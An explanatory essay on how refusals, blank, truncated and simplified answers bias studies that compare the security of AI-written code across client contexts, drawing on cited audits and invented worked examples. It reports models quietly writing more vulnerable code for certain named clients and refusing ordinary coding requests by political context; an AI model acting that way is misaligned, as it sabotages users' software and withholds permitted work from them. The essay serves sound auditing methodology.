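# Refusal and incomplete answers as a source of bias in code-security comparisons

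## Comparing code security when some requests get no code

A code model is a large language model that writes programs from instructions in ordinary language. Security researchers have begun to ask whether its code becomes less secure when the instructions name a particular client, country or sector. They usually give the model the same programming task many times, change only the description of the client, and compare how often the code contains a security flaw.

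Comparing vulnerability rates requires code to compare, but models sometimes refuse to write it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code more often for some politically sensitive clients and refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans. A vulnerability rate computed only on finished code omits almost half of the Falun Gong requests, and the missing code might have differed in security from the code the model wrote.

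### Matched prompts and repeated requests

Most products built on a language model give it a system prompt followed by the user's message, which contains the task. The system prompt is a fixed instruction that the model's provider or the company deploying it writes in advance. Neumann (2025), in *Position is Power*, notes that system prompts take precedence over what the user types and are hidden from end users. Studies of client identity often name the client in the system prompt. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 test of five code models, began its system prompt with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added a phrase such as "for a United States federal agency" or "for a local restaurant". The wording of the task stayed the same.

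This is a matched-prompt comparison, a design that *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces to labour economics, where researchers sent out identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names and counted the call-backs. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) applies it to chat models, where each prompt appears in eight versions that differ only in the age, gender and nationality of the person asking. If nothing else differs, the description of the person asking must account for any systematic difference in the answers.

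Models also react to meaningless changes in a prompt, so a difference in their answers may not be systematic. *Compared to What?* (2026) repeated an experiment that had swapped patients' genders, but instead of swapping genders it paraphrased one sentence in each prompt, and found that answers changed in much the same way. A code study therefore needs harmless variations to compare against. Booz Allen included a football fan club and a hobby photographer for this purpose.

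The résumé studies had an advantage over code studies because they counted call-backs, so an employer who did not call back still gave the researcher a result. When a model refuses to write a program, the researcher learns something about when the model refuses, but not how secure the program would have been.

Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a sound program one time and a flawed one the next. Researchers therefore repeat their prompts. CrowdStrike sent every prompt five times, Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, and *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) drew ten solutions per task from most of its models. Refusals vary between repeats too. Booz Allen observed the same phrase, on the same model, lead to a refusal in one repetition and degraded code in another. Repeats therefore also make it possible to estimate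 the probability that a model returns any code. Here, a request is one sending of one task in one context, and a repeat counts as a new request. Scored code is an answer containing code that the study judged for vulnerabilities, and the completion rate is the share of requests in a context that yield scored code.

### Vulnerabilities and the three ways of scoring code

The American non-profit MITRE hosts the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that numbers each type of weakness. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from an underlying weakness, that an attacker can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. MITRE's *New to CWE* uses the example of hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), passwords or keys written into the source code, where an administrator cannot change them. SQL injection (CWE-89), in which text from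 an attacker becomes part of a database command, ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Missing authorization (CWE-862), in which the program never checks whether users may do what they ask, ranks fourth. Some studies look for one CWE class per task and others for any flaw at all, so their rates are not directly comparable.

Static analysis, in which a program reads the code without running it and reports patterns that match its rules, takes the least effort to score. It gives the same result every time and, as *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out, covers paths through the code that no test exercises. But it misses many vulnerabilities. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) checked two popular analysers against human labels on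 1,080 samples of model-written code, 39% of which the reviewers found vulnerable. CodeQL caught only 34% of the vulnerable samples, and a third of its alarms were false. Semgrep caught 54%, and nearly half its alarms were false. Semgrep still rated 60% of the samples secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, because its missed vulnerabilities and false alarms happened to nearly cancel out.

Errors of this size shrink the measured difference between contexts even when the error rates are the same in both. CodeQL's figures imply that it flags about 34% of vulnerable samples and about 11% of secure ones, so a true gap of six percentage points between two contexts would appear as roughly 1.4 points.

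Many recent studies instead use a judging model, a second language model that reads the code and grades it. CrowdStrike's judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when compared with a human annotator on 85 answers. The value of such a figure depends on the human annotator. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), two engineers with seven and eight years of experience labelled the same 50 samples under the same definition and agreed on only 33 (66%). One called 30 samples secure and the other 17, so they differed mainly in strictness. The judging model agreed with each engineer more often (74% and 72%) than they agreed with each other. This result supports using the judge, but it also suggests that "vulnerable" has no single settled meaning. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* adds that judges'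 verdicts vary widely with the prompt and the context. That is a reason to hide the client's name from the judge, since the name could also affect the verdict.

The third method is to run the program and attack it. Vero and colleagues built 392 tasks by combining 28 web backends (the server side of an application) with 14 programming frameworks. They start each generated backend in an isolated container, test whether it works, and then try attacks that security experts wrote for that kind of application. A successful attack proves that the program is insecure. If every attack fails, the program might still be vulnerable to other attacks, so they treat the share of programs they find secure as an upper bound.

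Attacks also find flaws that analysers miss. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, took 654 Python files in which two analysers had found nothing and obtained runtime evidence of an exploitable flaw in 95 of them, about one in seven. The files came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable code, so the proportion is weak evidence about everyday programs. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports a far larger discrepancy, finding that CodeQL overstated security by a factor of 7.4 to 21.6. However, it counted code as secure only if the code also passed functional tests, so some of the discrepancy must come from programs that did not work.

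None of the three methods can score a program that does not exist. An analyser run on an empty file finds no flaws, and a script that doesn't check for empty files would record the file as clean. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of C and C++ code, found that several models often returned no code at all. For one prompt, its ordinary coding assistant refused, while the version designed to write secure code produced a vulnerable program. If only finished code is counted, this prompt adds a flaw to the secure version's record and nothing to the ordinary version's. In Booz Allen's tests, refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs (30%) to be scored for vulnerabilities.

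### An invented example

Suppose that a model receives 1,000 requests in a neutral context and the same 1,000 in a politically sensitive one, and that the scoring makes no mistakes, so missing code is the only difficulty. The numbers below are invented, though some are close to the rates that CrowdStrike published.

| Invented example | Neutral context | Sensitive context |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
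| Answers with scored code | 950 | 550 |
| – of these, vulnerable | 190 | 143 |
| – of these, secure | 760 | 407 |
| Requests without scored code | 50 | 450 |
| Completion rate | 95.0% | 55.0% |
| Vulnerability rate among scored code | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| Vulnerable code per request | 19.0% | 14.3% |

Two correct calculations on the same 2,000 requests give opposite results. Vulnerable code from the model is 30% more common for sensitive clients as a share of scored answers, but a quarter less common as a share of all requests.

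A larger sample would not settle the matter, because more requests at the same rates would only make both claims look firmer. If the requests were independent, each of the two differences would be more than two and a half standard errors from zero, so both claims would already pass a conventional test of statistical significance. Repeats of one task resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

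A little notation shows where the disagreement comes from. For each request, let

- A be the context, with A = 0 for neutral and A = 1 for sensitive;
- S = 1 if the study scored code from the answer, and S = 0 if it did not;
- V = 1 if the scored code was vulnerable, and V = 0 if it was secure.

V has a value only where S = 1. The completion rate is then P(S = 1 | A), the probability of scored code given the context. The vulnerability rate among scored code is P(V = 1 | S = 1, A), and vulnerable code per request is P(S = 1, V = 1 | A). One identity connects them:

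P(S = 1, V = 1 | A) = P(S = 1 | A) × P(V = 1 | S = 1, A)

The per-request vulnerability rate is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.190 in the neutral context and 0.55 × 0.26 = 0.143 in the sensitive one. Moving from neutral to sensitive multiplies the vulnerability rate among scored code by 1.30 and the completion rate by 0.58, so the per-request rate is multiplied by 0.75. The per-request rate falls whenever completion shrinks by a larger factor than the vulnerability rate among scored code grows. With the other figures unchanged, it is lower in the sensitive context whenever completion there is below about 73%, even though the vulnerability rate among scored code is higher.

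The identity also shows that the lower per-request figure counts the 450 requests without scored code together with the 407 secure programs, as cases in which the client received no known flaw. Whether this grouping is sensible depends on who is using the figure.

### The developer and the auditor

A developer choosing a model for the sensitive client's work has little reason to be reassured by the fall from 19.0% to 14.3% in the share of requests that yield insecure code. Developers whom a model turns away usually reword the request or try another model, and any flaws in the program they eventually get are not counted. The rise to 26.0% in the share of returned programs that are insecure is more useful once the developer has code, because it indicates how carefully to review it. But it does not show that the chance of getting a secure program from a single request has dropped from 76.0%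 to 40.7%.

Comparing several models makes this worse, because they refuse at very different rates. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) summarises the Booz Allen results. It reports that mean refusal rates on tasks touching subjects that Beijing treats as off-limits ranged from 2% for the American model Claude Opus 4.6 to 80% for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5. A ranking based on finished code would therefore cover nearly all of these tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 but only about a fifth of them for MiniMax M2.5.

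An auditor worries about a different problem, hidden conditional behaviour, in which a model writes worse code when a certain cue appears in the prompt, whether by someone's design or as a side effect of training. Booz Allen considers quietly degraded code much harder to detect than a refusal, because the answer looks cooperative. The auditor wants to know whether naming the client made the code worse, and neither headline in the invented example establishes that. The 550 programs for the sensitive client may answer a different mix of tasks from the 950 for the neutral one. If the model mostly declined tasks it would have handled safely, the rate among scored code could reach 26% without any program having got worse, and the auditor would wrongly accuse the model's developer. The true deterioration could exceed six points if the model instead mostly declined the tasks on which its code would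 have been worst.

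## Refused, empty, cut-off and simplified answers

The auditor in the invented example cannot tell how secure the 450 missing programs would have been. Programs can be missing for different reasons. A model may refuse explicitly, explain a solution without writing it, or reach its output limit partway through. Researchers who count all of these as refusals will misinterpret their data. Other answers contain working code that does less than the task required. These programs are included in the vulnerability rate like any others, although their reduced functionality leaves fewer opportunities for vulnerabilities.

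### Seven kinds of answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and whoever runs a study limits the number of tokens in each answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working first, and this counts towards the limit too. The service that runs a model normally reports why the model stopped. AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, a documentation page for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, lists different stop reasons for answers that ended normally, reached the token limit, were blocked by a content filter or came out malformed.

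A researcher can sort answers that lack a full solution into seven kinds by looking at each answer's stop reason and text alongside the task.

| Kind of answer | What comes back | How to tell it from its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | A statement that the model will not write the code | An explanation without code contains no such statement |
| Explanation without code | Steps, advice or a question to the user | The text takes up the task but leaves the programming to the reader |
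| Empty output | Nothing, or only blank space | The model ended normally, so the token limit is not the cause |
| Cut-off output | Whatever the model had written at the token limit, possibly nothing | The stop reason names the limit |
| Code that does not parse | Code that breaks the grammar of its language | The model ended normally, so the fault lies in the code |
| Stub | Valid code with placeholders where the work should be | No main function does its job |
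| Simplified code | Working code that leaves out part of the task | It runs, and only a comparison with the task reveals the omission |

Classification has to start with the stop reason, because a cut-off answer can look like almost anything else in the table. A program cut off between two functions still parses and looks like simplified code, while a response cut off during the reasoning leaves the answer blank.

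Refusals, explanations and empty outputs never yield scored code. Other kinds of answer may or may not, depending on the study's rules, so two studies could report different completion rates for the same answers. Whether code can be scored also depends on the programming language. Python code parses if its syntax is correct, but some analysers can read C code only if it compiles, and a complete C program may fail to compile because a library is missing.

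### Cases on the boundary

A reasoning model may plan or even draft a whole program in its reasoning and then answer that it cannot help. This is an explicit refusal, because the developer receives no code. The reasoning is worth keeping because it shows that the model understood the task and declined late, but researchers should not score the draft. The model never offered it as finished code, and some services hide the reasoning, so the same behaviour would count as code on one service and as a refusal on another. A script that searches the entire output for code can score the draft by mistake.

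Some refusals include code. A model may decline to write a program that stores passwords in plain text and offer one that hashes them instead. If the substitute does what the task asked, its code is scored even if the answer opens by declining; otherwise, the answer is a refusal with an example. A filter that searches for apologies would discard usable programs, because the wording alone doesn't show whether the code does the task.

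A web application without a login is harder to classify. Suppose the task called for user accounts, and the model wrote an application that stores members' details and shows them to any visitor. The model simplified the task by omitting the login, and the application also has the missing-authorization weakness (CWE-862) because it exposes private data. A scheme that allows only one label would omit one of these facts. If the model had instead left out both the accounts and the members' details and produced a page of public announcements, the application would still be simplified, but it would have no private data to expose.

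The two applications differ in whether the code, as written, lets someone do harm, which a researcher can assess separately from whether the program is complete. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cryptographic code, uses a similar rule and treats the omission of a security-critical step as a vulnerability unless the prompt assigns that step to another part of the system. The rule is sensible for encryption, where a missing step usually leaves data exposed. For whole applications, it should also require that there is something left to protect.

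### How three studies count answers without code

*LLM-CSEC* analyzes missing answers separately. The study sent 84 prompts to ten models, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with one that praised the model's skill at writing secure code. The models failed to produce code for 4 of 840 requests under the ordinary prompt and for 30 of 840 under the security prompt. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, accounted for 22 of the 30. The paper classes 17 of these as refusals on security grounds and five as descriptions of a procedure or requests for more detail. In one case, Llama 2 advised against storing passwords in a raw array when it could have written a program that handled them safely.

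The vulnerability rate in *LLM-CSEC* still leaves these requests out. CodeQL flagged 8 of Llama 2's 83 programs (10%) under the ordinary prompt and 3 of 62 (5%) under the security prompt, so the rate halved while the number of programs fell by a quarter. *LLM-CSEC* raises this concern but keeps Llama 2 in the comparison, arguing that its refusals reflected caution. That may be a fair judgement of the model's approach to risk, but it is not evidence about the security of its code. Files that failed to compile lower the rate further, because CodeQL could not analyse them but they still counted in the denominator, as if they were secure. Llama 2 was among the three models with the most such files.

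Manolov and colleagues instead extract the code from each answer and pass it to a judging model. If the extraction fails, they pass on the whole answer as if it were code. Refusals therefore stay in the denominator and could raise or lower the vulnerability rate. The judge must cite specific lines for every flaw, and a refusal has no code to cite, so it should usually pass as clean and lower the rate. But they also instruct the judge to flag missing authentication, which in cryptography means a check that nobody has altered a message, and the judge might flag a refusal for lacking one. It might also count a refusal as vulnerable code if the refusal quotes the insecure line that led to it.

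This ambiguity affects one of the benchmark's stranger results. Each task came in three versions, with bad security advice, no advice or good advice. GPT-5.1 Codex produced flaws in 65.3% of its answers when given bad advice and 73.6% when given none. Perhaps the model detected the bad advice and produced safer code. It may also have refused some of those requests, and refusals counted as clean code would also lower the rate. The vulnerability rates alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

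Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SECDRIFT*, resend a refused prompt once and exclude the refusal. They also exclude explanations without code, but keep code that does not parse. Resending hides part of any difference in refusal rates between contexts. If a model refuses 45% of requests in one context and 5% in another, and attempts are independent, then about 20% and 0.25% of requests still lack code after the second attempt, so the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 20. The second attempt also adds programs from requests that the model first refused, which may differ from the other requests.

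The effect of these rules is easiest to see on one set of answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 requests produce 50 programs that parse, of which 10 are vulnerable, along with 10 programs that do not parse, 25 refusals and 15 empty outputs. The analyser finds nothing in the programs that do not parse or in the empty outputs, and nobody re-sends a prompt.

| Rule applied to the same 100 answers | Calculation | Vulnerability rate |
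|---|---|---|
| Score only code that parses | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Score all code, including code that does not parse | 10 of 60 | 17% |
| Score every answer, and refusals pass as clean | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Score every answer, and the judge flags every refusal | 35 of 100 | 35% |

The last figure is an extreme that a competent judge would not reach. Even without it, the choice of handling rule alone can double the rate. If refusals are more common in one context than in another, the rule will also change the difference between their rates.

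### Industry framing and a mostly silent model

The benchmark by Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, published in July 2026, shows how much this matters. It tested whether models write less secure code for critical industries. Seven models received nine Python tasks, each built around one weakness class, in three forms. The baseline form was neutral. The industry form set the task in one of eight sectors, including nuclear power, defence and healthcare, for example by mentioning a reactor monitoring system. The matched form replaced general terms with sector terms ("component database" for "database") and changed nothing else. Running each prompt five times produced 5,355 requests. Two static analysers, Semgrep and the Python tool Bandit, examined the code, and a finding from either counted as a vulnerability.

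GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, returned nothing for any of its 765 requests. DeepSeek R1 returned code for 327 of 765 (43%). The other five models returned code every time, so they account for 225 of the 235 baseline programs and 1,800 of the programs in each of the other two forms, and DeepSeek R1 must have written the rest.

| | Baseline | Matched wording | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
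| Requests | 315 | 2,520 | 2,520 |
| Programs scored | 235 | 1,958 | 1,959 |
| Flagged | 33 (14.0%) | 259 (13.2%) | 223 (11.4%) |
| DeepSeek R1's programs | 10 | 158 | 159 |
| DeepSeek R1's flagged programs | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Flagged without DeepSeek R1 | 33 of 225 (14.7%) | 255 of 1,800 (14.2%) | 221 of 1,800 (12.3%) |

Industry framing was associated with slightly fewer flags, but the difference of 2.7 percentage points is well within chance (p = 0.24). Rates for the eight sectors ranged from 9.4% for emergency services to 13.5% for nuclear power, and none differed detectably from the baseline. However, the test could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more, so it would probably have missed a six-point effect like the one in the first invented example. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also wrote prompts for e-commerce and online education, which are not on the American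 government's list of critical sectors. These prompts had a rate of 10.5%, close to the 11.4% for critical industries (p = 0.63).

Nearly all the change in the flag rate comes from two tasks. In one, the program loads saved data and risks insecure deserialization (CWE-502), where a tampered file can make it run an attacker's code. The analysers flagged all 25 baseline programs for this task and 88.3% of the industry programs. In the other, the program reads a file and risks path traversal (CWE-22), where a crafted file name leads outside the permitted folder. The flag rate for this task fell from 16% to 1.4%. Flags for a third weakness, command injection, rose from 16% to 19.5%, and the other six tasks produced no flags in any form.

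A regression comparing answers within the same task and model found that the odds of a flag under industry framing were 0.38 times the baseline odds (95% interval 0.28 to 0.51). The framing may not have caused this difference, because the industry prompts also dropped the function signature (the list of inputs the function must accept) and the worked example from all nine tasks. The matched prompts kept both, and their flag rate was only 0.8 points below the baseline (p = 0.76).

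DeepSeek R1's empty outputs had little effect on these results. It returned nothing for 77.8% of baseline requests, 56.1% of matched requests and 55.8% of industry requests, so it supplied 4% of the baseline programs but 8% of the industry programs. Because the analysers rarely flagged its code, its larger share lowered the industry rate slightly. Excluding DeepSeek R1 narrowed the gap between baseline and industry from 2.7 to 2.4 points and did not change the conclusion.

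Most of the spread between models comes from DeepSeek R1. The analysers flagged 6 of its 327 programs (1.8%, or 0.8% of its requests), while the next-lowest rate per program was 11.6%. The models span 14.2 points with DeepSeek R1 included and 4.5 without it, which is close to the 4.0-point spread between sectors. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran point this out and warn readers about the 1.8%. Counting per request would make the ranking worse, because GPT-OSS 120B returned no programs and would rank first with a rate of 0%.

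They nevertheless conclude that choosing a model improves security more reliably than changing the framing, because the differences between models persist across conditions. Their breakdown supports this only weakly. Gemma 3 27B has the highest baseline rate (20%), but its rate in every sector is between 4% and 13%, and its average across sectors is about the lowest of the five models that always answered.

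DeepSeek R1's low rate owes much to which tasks it completed. For each of seven tasks, the paper reports how many baseline programs went through functional tests. The five reliable models account for 25 programs per task, so any beyond 25 are DeepSeek R1's. Three tasks have 28 programs and four have exactly 25. Nine of DeepSeek R1's ten baseline programs were therefore for a database search, a profile page and a random token, and the tenth was for one of the two remaining tasks, which needed a network. The analysers never flagged any model's code for any of these tasks. DeepSeek R1 wrote no baseline code for the three tasks that could produce a flag, so its baseline rate was bound to be zero.

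Code without flags could also be vulnerable. Two human reviewers examined 90 programs from the six tasks without flags and judged 24 of them vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 profile pages. Three of DeepSeek R1's ten baseline programs were profile pages.

The industry prompts show the same imbalance. DeepSeek R1 wrote code for 5 of its 40 deserialization requests, according to the only set of whole-number counts that fits the published, rounded percentages. Deserialization produced about four-fifths of the other models' flags.

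### Whether the empty answers were refusals

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran call DeepSeek R1 "abstention-prone" and attribute the empty answers to the models rather than the infrastructure, because every empty answer came back after a normal delay and without an error message. This rules out crashes and lost connections but not the token limit, since a model that reaches its limit also returns normally, without an error.

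The study capped every answer at 2,048 tokens. AWS's *DeepSeek models*, the documentation for DeepSeek R1 on Bedrock, the service the study used, recommends a limit of up to 8,192 tokens, four times as many. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to its own models, warns that reasoning can use up the whole allowance before any visible text appears and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes answers that all stopped at exactly 2,048 tokens without producing visible text.

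Several details of the study fit this explanation better than they fit refusal:

- DeepSeek R1's 438 missing answers were all blank. A model that declines usually says so, and no refusal in words remains in the final data, although the second attempt could have replaced some.
- Blanks were more common for neutral prompts than for prompts about defence or nuclear power, the reverse of what caution would predict. The baseline has only nine different prompts, so this difference could be chance.
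- Blank answers took slightly longer than answers with code, with medians of 13.4 and 11.4 seconds. A short refusal ought to be faster. If the blank answers ran to the limit at the same speed, a typical successful answer used about 1,700 of the 2,048 tokens and only just fitted.
- By the paper's counts, 76 programs in the whole study did not parse, and 71 of them were DeepSeek R1's. Code that stops in mid-line would look like this.

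The paper reports no stop reasons or token counts and includes no repeat run with a higher token limit, so truncation by the limit is only an inference, though a likely one for DeepSeek R1. Stop reasons would settle the question, because AWS documents a specific value for answers that exceed the limit.

The empty answers from GPT-OSS 120B are harder to explain. In *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*, a developer who occasionally got blank answers from this model reported that a higher token limit and less reasoning helped. But the benchmark's tasks were short, so it would be surprising if all 765 attempts ran out of tokens. An error in reading the answers is at least as plausible. Bedrock can return a model's reasoning and its final text as separate blocks, and a program that looks for text only in the first block could find none every time. This is also a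 guess, which the raw responses could confirm or refute.

If the token limit caused the blanks, they are weak evidence of DeepSeek R1's willingness to write code, because the limit suited five of the models but not a model that reasons at length. The same limit could also create a false difference between contexts. If naming a controversial client made a model reason for longer before answering, more of its answers would hit the limit and its completion rate would fall. The study would then report differential refusal even though the model had never refused. Researchers can guard against this by raising the limit until almost no answer reaches it in any context, and by publishing the stop reasons for each context.

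### When simpler code looks safer

A program that does less gives an attacker less to work with. Call a step security-relevant if a mistake in it could create a vulnerability, such as querying a database, opening a file that a user named, or checking a password. If a program has k such operations and each independently has a probability q of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is

P(at least one flaw) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

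Suppose the model builds a full application with ten such operations for one client and a reduced version with four for another.

| Flaw chance per operation | Ten operations | Four operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 19% |
| 8% | 57% | 28% |

At the same level of care, the reduced application is less than half as likely to be vulnerable as the full one. If the model also writes less careful code, and the chance of a flaw in each operation rises from 5% to 8%, the reduced application still has only a 28% chance of being vulnerable, against 40% for the full one. In a study, the second client's code would appear safer, even though that client received less software and each part of it was more likely to contain a flaw. The chance of a flaw in each operation would have to reach 12% before the two applications looked equally vulnerable.

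Real flaws tend to occur together. A model that fails to clean user input in one query will probably fail to do so in the next. If the operations in a program were always either all safe or all flawed, the number of operations would make no difference. Real programs fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence, so the table probably overstates the effect. The effect still runs in the same direction as long as additional operations add some risk.

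Checks by Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran suggest that the models in their benchmark did not lower the industry rate by writing emptier programs. The benchmark counts a program as well formed if it parses and defines at least one function that is more than a stub. By this standard, 97.9% of baseline programs, 98.3% of matched programs and 97.1% of industry programs were well formed. Among the five models that always answered, industry programs were also 15% to 45% longer than baseline programs. These checks rule out stubs and drastic shortening, but not subtler simplification, such as leaving out a password check.

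The prompts changed the interface from the baseline in six of the nine tasks, and in three of those they also changed the operation. For the path-traversal task, the baseline function accepted two inputs and the industry version only one, because the prompt fixed the base folder. This left one fewer input to mishandle in the task where the flag rate fell from 16% to 1.4%. The researchers may have simplified this task when they wrote the prompt.

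### Correcting for simplification

Dividing flaws by lines of code is the easiest correction but the least trustworthy, because stylistic choices such as comments, blank lines and error messages add length without adding risk. In the benchmark's published averages for the five reliable models, programs grew from about 43 lines at baseline to 57 under industry framing. Flagged programs per 1,000 lines therefore fell from 3.4 to 2.2, or by more than a third, while the share of programs with a flag fell by only about a sixth. The correction would more than double the relative size of the apparent effect, which may not be real.

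Counting flaws per operation comes closer to what the auditor wants to know. In the example above, this measure would recover the 5% and the 8% and show that the code had become worse. But someone has to count the operations, and counting only those in the finished program misses any that were left out, such as a login. The auditor can avoid this by listing the operations the task requires before any code is written, then marking each as done safely, done unsafely or left out. Operations also differ in difficulty, so a fair comparison would match operations of the same kind, such as password handling or file access. This takes more work than running an analyser, and Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, despite their other checks, report no rate per operation.

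A fixed interface prevents part of the problem. If the prompt specifies each function's inputs and outputs and gives an example, as the matched prompts do, every answer has to attempt roughly the same job. But such prompts are less realistic, because developers often leave these details open, and a model might cut corners for one client in the choices that a fixed interface removes. A function can also have the right inputs and outputs but skip a check inside.

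Functional tests address that last weakness by running the program to check that it does what the task asked. They depend on a fixed interface, because each test calls a specific function. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran could run theirs only at baseline, where 95.7% of 184 programs passed. The industry prompts had changed names and inputs, so many failures there would have come from the new prompt rather than worse code. Some of the few baseline failures also came from the test set-up, such as a missing library.

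Scoring security only for programs that pass the tests discards answers a second time, and the discarded ones may again differ between contexts. Suppose each context has 100 easy requests and 100 hard ones, and 10% of the easy programs and 40% of the hard ones are vulnerable, whether or not they pass the tests. If every program passes in the neutral context, the vulnerability rate is 25%. If all the easy programs but only 40 of the hard ones pass in the sensitive context, the rate among passing programs falls to 19%. Code in the sensitive context then appears safer, although the vulnerability rates for easy and hard requests did not change and 60 programs did not work. It is safer to keep every program in the data and record its test result beside its security result, which is the starting point for metrics that combine the two.

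## How scoring only completed code biases the comparison

A refusal prevents a program from being written, and a functional test excludes programs that fail it. Both happen after the model receives a prompt naming the client, so the client's name can influence which programs are left to compare.

Matching the prompts doesn't prevent this bias. Both contexts start with the same tasks in the same numbers, but the model may refuse or only partly answer different tasks in each. If the researcher then computes a vulnerability rate on the finished programs alone, the programs from one context may cover a different mix of tasks from those in the other.

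### Two causes of a missing program

The bias can arise when both the context and the risk of the task affect whether the model completes the code. The model declines more often for some clients, and it may also decline more often when a task is risky, meaning that its code for the task is more likely to contain a flaw. For example, a model might decline to write a login page, which handles passwords and personal data, more readily than a date converter. In a causal diagram, arrows would run from context to completion, from task risk to completion and from task risk to vulnerability. The bias can arise even if context has no effect on vulnerability, which is the effect the auditor is looking for.

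Every task was sent in both contexts, so context and task risk are unrelated across all requests. They can become related when only finished programs are scored. Suppose a model refuses the sensitive client's login tasks and little else. The finished programs for that client will then include fewer login pages than those for the neutral client. Because login pages are vulnerable more often, the neutral client's programs will contain more flaws, and the sensitive context will appear to have improved the code.

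In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) described this pattern for epidemiologists, who used the term "selection bias" for many seemingly separate problems. They argued that these problems share one structure. In each, the analysis covers only cases with a particular value of some variable, and both the exposure (or a cause of it) and the outcome (or a cause of it) influence that variable.

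One of their examples closely resembles refusals. In it, a trial tests an HIV drug that does nothing to prevent AIDS. Some patients on the drug leave because of side effects, and the sickest patients in both groups leave because they are too ill to attend. Among the patients who stay, those on the drug are then generally less likely to be very sick than those not taking it, so they develop AIDS less often and the useless drug appears to work. The drug corresponds to the sensitive context, severe illness to a risky task, and leaving the trial to a refusal.

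Hernán and colleagues point out that randomized trials can also be biased this way, because patients drop out after randomization. Answers that hit the token limit can distort a comparison just as refusals do, because the reason an outcome is missing does not matter.

Hernán and colleagues use "confounding" for bias that comes from a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. Smoking, for instance, leads people both to carry matches and to develop lung cancer. A matched-prompt study has no such common cause, because the researcher chose the context without regard to the task. People often call this problem a confound anyway, using the term loosely. Even specialists do this. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, writes that analysing only the cases with a response "induces confounding". The label matters mainly because it suggests random assignment as the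 remedy, and a code study already has the equivalent. Matching the prompts more closely would not correct for programs that the model never wrote.

### A difference with no effect behind it

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests in a neutral context and 1,000 in a sensitive one, each set split evenly between login pages and small utilities such as date converters. Its login code is vulnerable 30% of the time and its utility code 10% of the time, whoever the client is, so the context has no effect on the security of the code it writes. The model answers every neutral request but refuses 450 of the sensitive ones. The vulnerability rate of the code it completes in the sensitive context then depends on how many of the refused requests were for login pages.

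| Context and refusals | Login programs (vulnerable) | Utility programs (vulnerable) | Vulnerability rate among scored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no refusals | 500 (150) | 500 (50) | 200 of 1,000 = 20.0% |
| Sensitive, 10% of login and 80% of utility tasks refused | 450 (135) | 100 (10) | 145 of 550 = 26.4% |
| Sensitive, 80% of login and 10% of utility tasks refused | 100 (30) | 450 (45) | 75 of 550 = 13.6% |

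The model appears to write worse code for the sensitive client if it mostly refuses utility tasks, and better code if it mostly refuses login tasks. If it refuses 45% of each, the rate stays at 20%. The overall refusal rate is 45% in all three cases, so readers can't use it to tell the direction of the error.

The auditor in the first invented example found almost the same rate, 26.0%, so the choice of tasks alone could explain that result too.

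A short formula gives the size of the error. For each kind of request in a given context, let c be its completion rate and r the chance that its code would be vulnerable. The vulnerability rate among scored code is the average of c × r divided by the average of c, which works out as

rate among scored code = average r + Cov(c, r) / average c

The covariance, Cov(c, r), is positive if the model completes risky requests more often than safe ones, and negative if it completes them less often. When the model mostly refuses utility tasks, the covariance is 0.035 and the average completion rate is 0.55, so the error is 0.035 / 0.55, or 6.4 percentage points. When it mostly refuses login tasks, the error is the same size but negative.

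In this example, 30% of login pages and 10% of utilities are vulnerable in both contexts, so a researcher who compared each kind of task separately would correctly find no effect.

### Refusals within a single task

Breaking results down by task does not remove the bias when the model's refusals depend on how a particular attempt is going. The model may start one attempt cooperatively and another reluctantly. Booz Allen observed that the same phrase led to a refusal in one repetition and degraded code in another. We would expect this if a single underlying reluctance caused both, though the observation does not prove that.

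Suppose that, for one task, the model always answers in the neutral context and its code is vulnerable 20% of the time. In the sensitive context, the model is reluctant in half the draws. Its code would be vulnerable in 40% of those draws and 20% of the others. If every draw produced code, the rate in the sensitive context would be 30%, ten percentage points above the neutral rate.

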